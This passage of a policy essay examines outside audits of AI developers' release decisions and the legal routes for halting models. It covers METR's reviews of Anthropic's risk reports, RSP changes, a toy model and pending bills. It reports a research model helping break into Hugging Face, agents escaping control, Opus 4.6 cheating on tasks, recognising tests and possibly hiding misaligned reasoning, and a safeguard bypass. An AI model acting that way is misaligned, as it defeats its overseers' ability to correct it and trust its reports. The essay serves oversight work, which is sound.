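The lack of access to the research model may be the most serious of these gaps. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model, and told the investigators that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just helped break into another company, but it meant that nobody could test whether the model would have behaved the same way on solvable tasks, or stopped if a person had objected. OpenAI presumably still has the encrypted model, and could let investigators run it on a machine with no outside connections.

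METR's proposal allowed for narrower first investigations that give the public basic facts quickly. The August report did well by that standard, since it came out four weeks after the work began. The questions about training, safeguards and OpenAI's response need a second stage, but the investigators mention no agreement to do one. METR's later work on OpenAI's largest training run may help answer the training questions, but it does not cover whether the safeguards that failed in July would work now.

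## Auditing a decision made by someone else

The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in could examine what OpenAI's agents did, but not what its managers had decided. Somebody at OpenAI chose to run tens of thousands of agents on a hacking benchmark with the safeguards then in place. An outsider auditing that choice would need to find out what the people responsible knew at the time, what else they could have done and who agreed to go ahead. Testing the model again would not reveal any of this, because how safe a model is doesn't show whether the executive who released it read the test results.

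### Reconstructing the decision

The auditor first establishes what the decision-makers knew, by collecting the test results, warnings and drafts that existed on the day and setting aside everything that arrived later. The auditor should also ask what they could easily have found out. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of its models helping someone make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons as "very low". It later discovered that contractors had been using its models without the filters that block such help. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company now rates the February risk as "low" and admits that it had not considered the contractors' platforms in its original assessment. An auditor would be unfair to blame whoever signed the February rating for ignoring a fact that nobody had noticed. But the gap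 lasted eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary written for security specialists, so an auditor can reasonably ask why nobody had listed all the places where people could use the models.

The auditor next examines which options the company considered. A company that weighed only "release now" against "never release" ignored most of its choices. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces Dario Amodei's reply to a critic, in which he writes that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February but offered them only to a limited set of partners until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. If the minutes of a release meeting include no middle course like this, the auditor should ask why.

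The auditor also needs the exact text of the criterion in force on the day of the decision, because companies revise their safety policies often.

To find out who approved the release, the auditor looks for a named person who had the authority to refuse and enough time to read the evidence. Anthropic's August risk report ran to 186 pages. If an executive signed a document that long within a few hours of receiving it, the signature would be weak evidence that they had read it. The auditor should also check whether anyone objected and what reply, if any, they got.

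Finally, the auditor asks what evidence would have led to a different decision. Ideally, the decision-makers wrote this down before they saw the results. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) recommends that Anthropic make clear which pieces of evidence would change its conclusion if they turned out differently. Without such a statement, the auditor can look at past releases. If no test result has ever delayed one, the tests may have had little influence on the decisions.

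### Bad outcomes and poor criteria

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a decision was sound. A developer that releases a model with a 30% chance of causing serious harm has a 70% chance of causing none, and a 34% chance of causing none across three such releases. A careful developer that never accepts more than a 1% chance per release could still have a 63% chance of causing serious harm at least once in 100 releases. An auditor who looked only at outcomes might therefore praise the first developer and condemn the second.

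A breach of the criterion is also different from a flaw in it. Suppose a company promises to hold back any model that scores above 50 on a test of biological knowledge. If it releases a model that scored 60, it has broken its promise, even if no harm follows. But if the test covers only textbook knowledge, a model that scored 40 might still be able to help someone make a weapon, even though releasing it would keep the promise.

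An auditor who had agreed to check only compliance would have to pass the second release. The report would be accurate, but many readers would take it to mean that the model was safe. The auditor should therefore give separate verdicts on whether the company met the criterion and whether the criterion was any good. The remedies also differ, since after a breach somebody needs to make the company keep its promise, whereas a poor criterion needs rewriting.

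### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are probably the fullest public record of an outsider examining a developer's reasoning. Anthropic argues in the reports that its models pose little risk of catastrophe, and METR judges that argument. The first three reviews concentrate on evidence and reasoning, and do not cover who approved the releases or which alternatives the approvers considered.

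*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that the risk that the company's deployed models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. METR had been working on its review since August. It read the unredacted report and a separate critique by an internal Anthropic team, and asked staff questions.

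METR's most useful contribution was to ask Anthropic for details about one of its answers. METR had given Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that training had not put pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. This matters because a model that loses reward for writing about bad behaviour may simply stop writing about it. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR also wanted to check the answers with employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them privately, but METR had interviewed only one by the time it published.

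METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that Claude Opus 4 might be reasoning about misaligned goals "instinctually", without writing anything down. An earlier version of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version listed three and nine. Some of the issues in the published version were new, so the difference isn't an exact count of what Anthropic fixed.

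Anthropic's next report, on Claude Opus 4.6, again called the risk very low but not negligible, and METR again agreed. But METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, published in March 2026, rates as "uncertain" one of Anthropic's four main supporting claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. METR thought the model could probably recognise the test scenarios as artificial. METR had also found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's own tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it had not checked the two models in exactly the same way. METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence on the limits of what the model could do by itself, and relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

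METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions and dropped objections in response to some of the answers. Other answers revealed problems. For example, Anthropic's scan of its training environments for incentives to seek power had failed to run on 4% of them, though a basic manual check suggested that these were no worse than the rest. Anthropic also disclosed that one of its sabotage experiments had methodological problems, and that the model was probably less capable of secret sabotage than the published score suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors.

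Anthropic revised its report in early March, and METR withdrew two significant issues and six minor ones. The significant issues were that Anthropic had assumed misalignment would come mainly from reinforcement learning, and that it had not explained clearly which abilities a model would need for sabotage. METR kept its objections about the survey and about models recognising tests. It published its reviews of both versions and recommended the review of the original. This is good practice, because a review of only the corrected text would not have shown how much needed correcting.

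In May, METR reviewed a different argument from Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic claimed there was a very low risk that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. Its main evidence was the same survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the survey's problems. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could still have reported that none thought it likely.

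Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic messaged those five to clarify what they meant, and four then chose "unlikely". The fifth never directly answered the question again, but Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR had no particular reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the employees hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. If a company follows up only with the people who gave worrying answers, the results will probably become more reassuring, even if it asks politely.

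METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of its own tests, and because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating any dangerous field of research. Private evidence from Anthropic also helped, but METR did not consider it sufficient.

METR's reliance on public use is reasonable for estimating the risk in May, but it makes the review less useful as a judgment on the release, because nobody had months of public use to look at when Anthropic released the model. In March, METR had likewise written that it would have been less confident without several quiet weeks of public use. To audit the release decision, METR would also have needed to assess how confident Anthropic could have been at the time of release. The May review suggests that the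 company's own evidence was too weak to support a rating of "very low", although that rating now seems to have been correct.

The August 2026 risk report raised Anthropic's rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called METR's review relatively lightweight. thezvi summarizes METR's position as questioning the methodology but agreeing that the risk is low. After feedback from Anthropic, METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions. The review appeared on 20 October, 97 days after the last date the report covered. METR had much less material than in its first review, so its agreement should count for less.

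Two weeks later, METR published a review of the August chapter on automated research, this time with extensive access to internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. In May, METR had accepted that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold Anthropic was then using.

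According to *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Anthropic set the threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. METR's best estimate was that Anthropic's pace in October was about double, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and it attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI. On these figures, the total pace reaches the threshold, but AI alone would have raised it only to about 1.8 times. Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July therefore depends on how one reads the criterion and how much of the speedup had already happened by then. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, read Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

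Anthropic's redactions make this hard for outsiders to settle, although METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that one of METR's co-authors received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. METR disclosed this and has since changed its rules to require a researcher in that position to step aside.

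### Did any release decision change?

The published reviews don't identify any release that Anthropic delayed, restricted or reversed because of METR. The timing alone makes this unsurprising for the earlier reviews. Anthropic released Opus 4 five months before the first review, and Opus 4.6 was in public use before METR finished either review of it.

METR also agreed every time that the risk was low, so the series can't show whether Anthropic would delay a model that METR considered too dangerous.

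The reviews clearly changed what Anthropic wrote, and may have changed some of its practices. In 2025, METR proposed that the company avoid unnecessary training pressure on models' reasoning, and found it promising that Anthropic suggested steps toward this for future models. Private comments may also have influenced later decisions without any public record. It is unclear whether the people who approved releases read METR's objections or only learned that METR had agreed overall.

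METR could make some of this visible by starting each review with a list of its earlier recommendations and what Anthropic did about them. For example, in March METR recommended raising monitoring coverage of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from 10% to nearly 100%. A line giving the current percentage would show whether Anthropic had acted on the advice.

Readers might also wonder whether Anthropic blocked less favourable reviews. It had the right to veto the reviews published in March, in May and on 20 October. For the first two, METR could say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people might have noticed if one had not appeared. Anthropic probably didn't use its veto to hide a review in those cases, though having the veto could still have made METR more cautious.

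### When the company also sets the criterion

An auditor needs to know which rule to apply, but the developer usually writes the rule and can rewrite it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, requires stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. The first version divided models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and in it Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3.

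In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the policy in force did not publicly define ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The levels now referred to sets of safety measures, and Anthropic no longer had to define the next one in advance.

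After the article appeared, Anthropic added that its current policy did set thresholds for the abilities that would require ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model approaching the next level, and that Anthropic still hadn't provided these. Anthropic denied that it could change the policy whenever it liked. Its chief executive and its responsible scaling officer must propose a change, and the board must approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to hold itself accountable.

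An auditor who applied the 2025 policy could have found that Anthropic complied, but under the 2023 policy the same auditor would have found at least a partial breach. Reporting only the compliance would hide the broken promise, and reporting only the breach would be unfair to a company that had changed its rules through a formal process. The auditor should report both results, with the date of the change and the company's reason for it.

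Timing helps to distinguish a sensible revision from a convenient one. If a company drops a requirement the week after a model fails it, the auditor should be very suspicious. Anthropic says it changed the system seven months before it released Opus 4, which is evidence against the idea that it did so to get this particular model out. On the other hand, the main list of policy changes on its website did not mention that the promise had gone, although Anthropic could have included it there if it wanted people to notice. Readers had to find it in a linked document that marked up the old text.

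Anthropic rewrote the policy again in 2026. Critics complained that the new version, RSP v3.0, abandons the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility, according to thezvi. In its account of the rewrite, Anthropic credits the old policy with showing that ASL-3 safeguards were feasible and with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks.

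Some commitments in the new policy still don't depend on what competitors do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic will keep at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. When a model reaches the threshold for high-stakes sabotage, the company promises to describe the model's abilities and how it monitors them. For automated research, it promises to pursue the relevant goals on a public list called the Frontier Safety Roadmap.

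An auditor can easily check whether Anthropic has kept its promise to publish a description. But a company could publish an excellent description of a dangerous model and release the model the same day without breaking that promise. The threshold for automated research has a similar weakness. If METR is right that Anthropic had crossed it by July, the company would have had to work on the goals in its roadmap, which 80,000 Hours describes as making its AI harder to steal and monitoring its internal development more closely. These steps are useful, but they don't commit the company to holding back a model.

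Anthropic also changed the threshold between the two reviews. The policy changes listed in the introduction to its August risk report include an updated threshold for automated AI research and new rules for reviewing the reports. Some of this may be an improvement. In May, METR had objected that AI could dangerously speed up research long before it automated all of it, and a threshold of two years of progress in one year comes closer to addressing that concern. It is unclear whether METR's objection prompted the update. Anthropic used different thresholds for the February and August ratings, which matters to anyone comparing them.

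### A toy model of a developer that ignores a correct audit

A developer can accept every finding in an audit and still release the model. Suppose a delay would cost the developer 100. If the model causes serious harm after release, the developer loses 50 and society as a whole loses 1,000. Let p be the probability that the release causes this harm.

The developer compares the cost of delay, 100, with its expected loss from release, 50p, where p is the probability of harm. Even if harm is certain, the expected loss is only 50, so the developer releases the model at any value of p. For society, delay also costs 100, but the expected loss from release is 1,000p, so society would prefer a delay whenever p is above 10%.

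Everyone initially thinks that p is 1%. An auditor then shows that it is 30%. The developer's expected loss rises from 0.5 to 15, which is still far less than 100, so the audit doesn't change the developer's decision.

Now suppose the auditor publishes the finding. If harm follows, the developer loses another 400, because customers, courts and regulators know it was warned. This raises its total loss from harm to 450 and lowers its threshold for delay to 100/450, or about 22%, so it delays when the probability of harm is 30%.

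| Probability of harm | Developer's expected loss, finding private | Developer's expected loss, finding published | Society's expected loss | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 4.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 15% | 7.5 | 67.5 | 150 | 100 |
| 30% | 15 | 135 | 300 | 100 |

In the middle row, society would prefer a delay, but the developer releases the model despite the published warning. Publication would have to add 950 to the developer's losses to bring the developer's threshold down to society's 10%.

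The figures also show why a developer might fight over what an auditor can publish. With p at 30%, the developer releases at an expected cost of 15 if the finding stays private and delays at a cost of 100 if it is published, so it would be willing to pay up to 85 to keep the finding private.

The extra loss of 400 occurs only if people connect the harm with the warning. At 30%, the developer prefers to delay only if it thinks the chance of people making that connection is at least 71%. If redactions remove the reasons for a finding, or the auditor words the finding vaguely, the developer can expect to escape some of the blame.

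The model assumes that both sides accept the auditor's estimate and care only about average losses. It also assumes that society loses the same 100 from a delay as the developer does, that society's 1,000 includes the developer's own loss before publication, and that a delay removes the danger completely. The last assumption matters a lot, because if a delay only halves the chance of harm, society should delay only when p is above 20%, and a developer with 450 at stake will delay only when p is above 44%.

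This example leaves out several important things. The developer might add safeguards or release the model to a few partners, either of which could cost much less than a full delay. A rival might release something equally dangerous the next month, so society would gain less from the delay. Many people at AI companies also care about harm to others for its own sake, so the developer's true threshold for delaying may be lower than its finances suggest. Auditors also make mistakes. If the true chance of harm was 1%, the published warning would have caused a delay with a total loss of 100 to avoid an expected loss of 10.

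### Forms of challenge

An auditor who disagrees with a decision can do so quietly or loudly. The forms of challenge below run from weakest to strongest.

| Form of challenge | What the auditor does | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Private comment | Tells the developer's staff what is wrong and gives them a chance to fix it | The wording of the safety report improves, but no test, safeguard or release date changes |
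| Written answer required | Sends numbered findings that the developer has to accept or reject, with reasons, by a fixed date | Answers arrive after the release, or promise to consider every point for the next model |
| Published dissent | Publishes the disagreement and the evidence for it | The developer quotes the auditor's overall agreement and leaves out the objections |
| Appeal to the board or a regulator | Takes the dispute to people above the managers who made the decision | The board asks the same managers to resolve it, or hears about it only after the release |
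| Public withdrawal | Stops work and announces why | The developer quickly hires a replacement, and nobody with influence asks what went wrong |

Private comments are good for correcting factual errors. Anthropic might never have corrected its answer about training pressure if METR's only option had been a public accusation. In the toy model, though, a private comment adds nothing to the developer's losses, so it works only on a developer that made an honest mistake or already wants to do the right thing.

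A finding is harder to ignore when the company must answer it, because the answer records who rejected the finding and why. METR's reviews describe much correspondence but no duty on Anthropic to publish a reply. After the November review, Sam McCandlish promised a report in the coming weeks on how well Anthropic is following its own policy, according to ETV Bharat. That report would be valuable if it directly addresses METR's view of the July models, but Anthropic set the deadline and can choose which points to cover.

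An auditor's freedom to publish dissent depends on the publication rights it negotiated at the start, and readers may miss that dissent if they stop at the first line. Auditors should therefore state their agreement and their dissent in the same sentence, as METR did in its November review with its agreement about catastrophic risk and its doubt about the threshold, because this makes it harder to quote one without the other.

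Auditors can appeal a decision only if someone is willing to hear the appeal. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi points out that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review of Anthropic's August report but had not used it. The White House accord would give auditors access to a board committee. A regulator may be able to do more than a board if the law lets it block a release.

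An auditor that withdraws publicly can attract a lot of attention, but it gives up its access and can usually do this only once. It also needs to explain why it withdrew, or readers can't tell whether it thought the model was dangerous or lacked the evidence to judge, as with Apollo's entry on Opus 4.6.

Auditors should usually start with private comments and escalate if they get no adequate answer. They should agree on a deadline for each step before the work begins, so that the developer can't treat escalation as a breach of trust. The deadlines need an exception for emergencies. An auditor who finds a 30% chance of serious harm two days before a release should go straight to the board.

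## Turning a finding into a stop: who can act on an audit

After an auditor tells the board that a release carries a 30% chance of serious harm, other people decide what to do. Several of them could halt the model, but as of December 2026 hardly any have a duty to read the audit before deciding. The table shows the main ways a finding could lead to a halt, the last three of which would need new laws.

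| Route | Who decides | How fast | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own policy | Executives | Hours | Whatever the policy says; the company can rewrite it |
| Board | Directors or a committee of them | Days | None fixed |
| Customers and insurers | Each buyer or insurer | Hours to a year, depending on the contract | None fixed |
| Lawsuit | A judge or jury | Days for an emergency order, often years for a verdict | Usually "more likely than not" for a verdict |
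| EU AI Act | European Commission | Months, judging by its first case | A breach of the Act, or serious concern about a systemic risk |
| US export controls, as used in June 2026 | Commerce Department | About 90 minutes | None made public |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Secretary of Commerce | Days | A preliminary determination, then "adequate evidence" |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | No deadline reported | Foreseeable, imminent risk of a catastrophe |
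| Law requiring a passed audit | The auditor or a testing agency | At once, since nothing is released without a pass | The developer has to prove that it meets the standard |

In every row but the last, whoever wants to stop the model has to make the case. This matters because evidence about AI is often too weak to prove either side right. A developer could release nothing if it had to prove that its model almost never fails, and almost anything if an auditor had to prove the opposite.

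### The company, its board and its customers

The developer can act faster than anyone else. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, so an audit that found a breach could support a lawsuit. But developers write their own frameworks and can change them if they publish a justification. On auditing, SB 53 only requires developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act also focuses on disclosure, and neither law requires an auditor's approval before a release.

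A board can order a stop in a single meeting, and the White House accord gives auditors a route to a board committee. But a board needs the cooperation of the people it overrules. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. A board that halted a valuable product on an auditor's advice could meet similar resistance, though the OpenAI dispute wasn't about an audit. The board would be in a better position if it had agreed with managers months earlier which findings would delay a release.

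Customers can stop buying, but this mostly protects themselves. In March 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label usually reserved for foreign adversaries, but Anthropic kept selling its models to others. An insurer can refuse to renew a developer's policy, but the developer can carry on without insurance unless the law requires it.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, four months after the Hugging Face break-in, California sued OpenAI over the attack. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

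A state that brings a civil case can get evidence that an auditor can't, because it can demand internal documents and question managers under oath. OpenAI's terms kept the outside investigators from judging whether its safeguards were adequate, which is close to the question California is now asking. A judge can also order a company to stop doing something before the trial, but whoever requests the order usually needs strong evidence that harm is coming, and outsiders rarely have that evidence before a release.

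Even a private audit has some force, because a company that received a written warning will find it hard to argue in a later lawsuit that nobody could have foreseen the harm. Unfortunately, this also gives the company's lawyers a reason to prefer that auditors report problems by phone rather than in writing.

### What the European Union can do

The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission's AI Office can request documents, obtain access to a model for testing and require a company to reduce a risk. In serious cases, it can seek to have the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover, and refusing a request for information is enough to incur one, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

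Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can require mitigation if an official evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The article sets no separate standard for a recall. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, so an outside auditor could make the finding that allows it to act. A report from an auditor that the company hired could only give the Commission a reason to begin an evaluation.

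In its guidance, the European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as its first tool of choice. If a company offers commitments during a formal dialogue, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. A serious finding may therefore lead to an enforceable promise instead of a stop. That could be a good result if an auditor later checks whether the company kept the promise.

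The first big case has moved slowly. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, convened a panel of scientific experts on 9 October to discuss the summer's break-ins by AI agents. On the panel's advice, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that their replies arrived on 24 November. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, or possibly in January. An agency that takes five or six months to open a case can't stop a release planned for next week, though it can still punish the company.

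The Act's reach is also unclear. Some lawyers argue that it covers only models already on the market. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they apply once a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market. The company would have lost control of the model by then. Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model concerns its availability on the market, so it might not stop the developer from using the model internally.

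### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The fastest stop so far relied on export-control law. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026), Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening.

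The order came after outside researchers at Amazon reportedly got around Fable 5's safeguards and made the model perform cybersecurity tasks that the safeguards should have blocked. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) also mentions warnings from other companies.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which the model identified a few minor, known software flaws. The company said other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. The US government, Britain's AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards, and none had found a bypass that worked broadly.

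Both sides could have been right about the facts, since a narrow bypass can exist even if nobody has found a broad one. They disagreed about how much the bypass added to what attackers could already do. An auditor could have tested this by giving the same code to several other public models. Anyone who hopes a finding will justify a stop should run that comparison before reporting it.

There was no public standard for judging the result. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. The two sides negotiated these terms in private, so outsiders can't tell whether the model became safer or the government changed its mind. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export-control law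 unprecedented and says it raises legal questions.

The government can also get a delay without a formal order. OpenAI postponed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Such a request leaves even less for a court or the public to examine than a formal order does.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, which has not become law, would create a legal process for such decisions. It went to two House committees on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), and its main sponsor hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

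The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If a verifier determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

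The secretary could then issue a provisional order the same day, based on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary could skip this step if the danger was too close to wait. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days to decide. The provisional order would expire within 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only on a new finding. At the hearing, the secretary would have to support the order with "adequate evidence," a phrase the bill does not define. Courts could not review the order until it became final, except on constitutional claims.

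This is fast enough to stop a release, and it covers development and internal use as well as sales. The main weakness is how it handles findings below the threshold. If a verifier reported that a developer's monitoring was inadequate but that no catastrophe was imminent, the developer would have 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about the verifier's recommendations. The verifier would then give an opinion on whether that is enough. The bill lists penalties for failing to hire a verifier, give it access or answer it, but none for giving a poor answer.

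Fathom (2026) supports the bill but wants the government to be able to push developers to close such gaps earlier. Otherwise developers might fix only the problems a verifier could call imminent, much as the reform in Gujarat cut the worst pollution but hardly raised compliance.

The summer's incidents show how high the threshold is. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have counted as a loss of control, which a developer would have to report within 72 hours. But it killed nobody, and it would be hard to show that it threatened $1 billion in damage, so the secretary might have had no grounds for a stop. The bypass of Fable 5 would have been an even weaker case. Under the bill, federal officials may restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through this process. The limit covers only restrictions made for that reason, however, so an official might try to avoid it by citing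 another reason, such as espionage.

A stop order is also useless if the developer can't carry it out. *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws* (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026) describes another bill from July, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require certain developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down. But no law can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded its weights.

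### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has been circulating its own draft bill, in which a judge would make the decision. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a similar process, with the same 72-hour deadline for evaluators and the same figures for deaths and damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington to halt a model, and no other agency could suspend one.

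Anthropic's preference for a judge is understandable after what happened in June, and a judge would offer protection against a stop ordered for political reasons. But the department and the judge would both have to agree. If the department requested a stop in 80% of true emergencies and the judge granted 80% of those requests, only 64% of true emergencies would end in a stop. Under the reported terms, the evaluator also couldn't go to the judge directly, so a finding that the department ignored would never reach the court.

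Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic is proposing rules for itself, which is a good reason to read them carefully, but the draft would let the government block models, a power Congress has not written into law.

Both proposals would also override state rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. A *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, names SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law as targets. If Congress passed either proposal and the Commerce Department then rarely used its powers, the states could do less to make up for it than they can now.

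### Making a passed audit a condition of release

A law could also forbid developers from releasing a model until it passes an audit. The closest bill in Congress, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A law that required a pass would demand more of developers, and it would have to define what counts as passing.

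Europe already requires manufacturers of riskier medical devices to get a certificate from a private body that a government has approved. One such body, the German company TÜV Rheinland, certified the quality system of the French manufacturer PIP, which was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone. Regulators took the implants off the market in 2010, after surgeons had put them into hundreds of thousands of women. TÜV said PIP had deceived it too, but in 2021 a French appeal court found TÜV negligent. TÜV had checked PIP's procedures and documents, but the fraud was in the gel. An AI auditor who certified a developer's procedures for approving releases could make the same kind of mistake.

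A shortage of auditors could also turn such a law into an accidental ban. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter, gives the example of a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months. The example is aimed at the FRONTIER Act, whose verifiers don't approve releases, but the argument is stronger for a law that requires a pass. The Foundation for American Innovation is more hopeful, and expects licensing to attract former AI engineers and people from the insurance industry. They might come eventually, but the field is still very small.

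### How often people follow advice they can ignore

Advisers without authority can still have a lot of influence. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, cannot force anyone to adopt its recommendations, but it says that recipients have adopted more than 80% of them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, cannot force compliance either, but it reports that roughly three quarters of its recommendations are carried out within four years.

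An adviser can raise its adoption rate by asking for less, so these rates are less encouraging for AI auditors than they look. Suppose an auditor could make 100 recommendations, and the developer would accept 60 of them. If the auditor makes all 100, its adoption rate is 60%. If it drops 25 of the 40 that it expects the developer to refuse, the rate rises to 80%, even though the developer accepts the same 60.

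The adoption rate also counts a small change as much as a large one. An auditor might make ten recommendations, eight that would each remove 1% of the risk and two that would each remove 20%. A developer that accepts only the eight has an adoption rate of 80%, but it has removed 8 of a possible 48 percentage points, or 17% of the available reduction. Some of the eight may also be changes it had already planned.

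Even a good recommendation can take decades to be adopted. The board began asking for automatic systems to stop trains from colliding after a crash in Darien, Connecticut, in 1969, but railroads thought the systems were too expensive. Congress required them in 2008, after a collision in Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people, and the railroads finished installing them in 2020. A recommendation like that would still count as adopted. But if a developer will replace an AI model within months, a recommendation about that model that takes even a year to adopt comes too late.

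Accident investigators also have advantages that AI auditors lack. They usually arrive after a disaster, when the public wants something done, and the Department of Transportation has to reply to them. An AI auditor typically warns a company about something that hasn't happened yet, and the company doesn't have to reply. An AI auditor that publishes an adoption rate should therefore state how important each recommendation was and include any it dropped because the developer objected.

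### Should auditors be able to stop a model?

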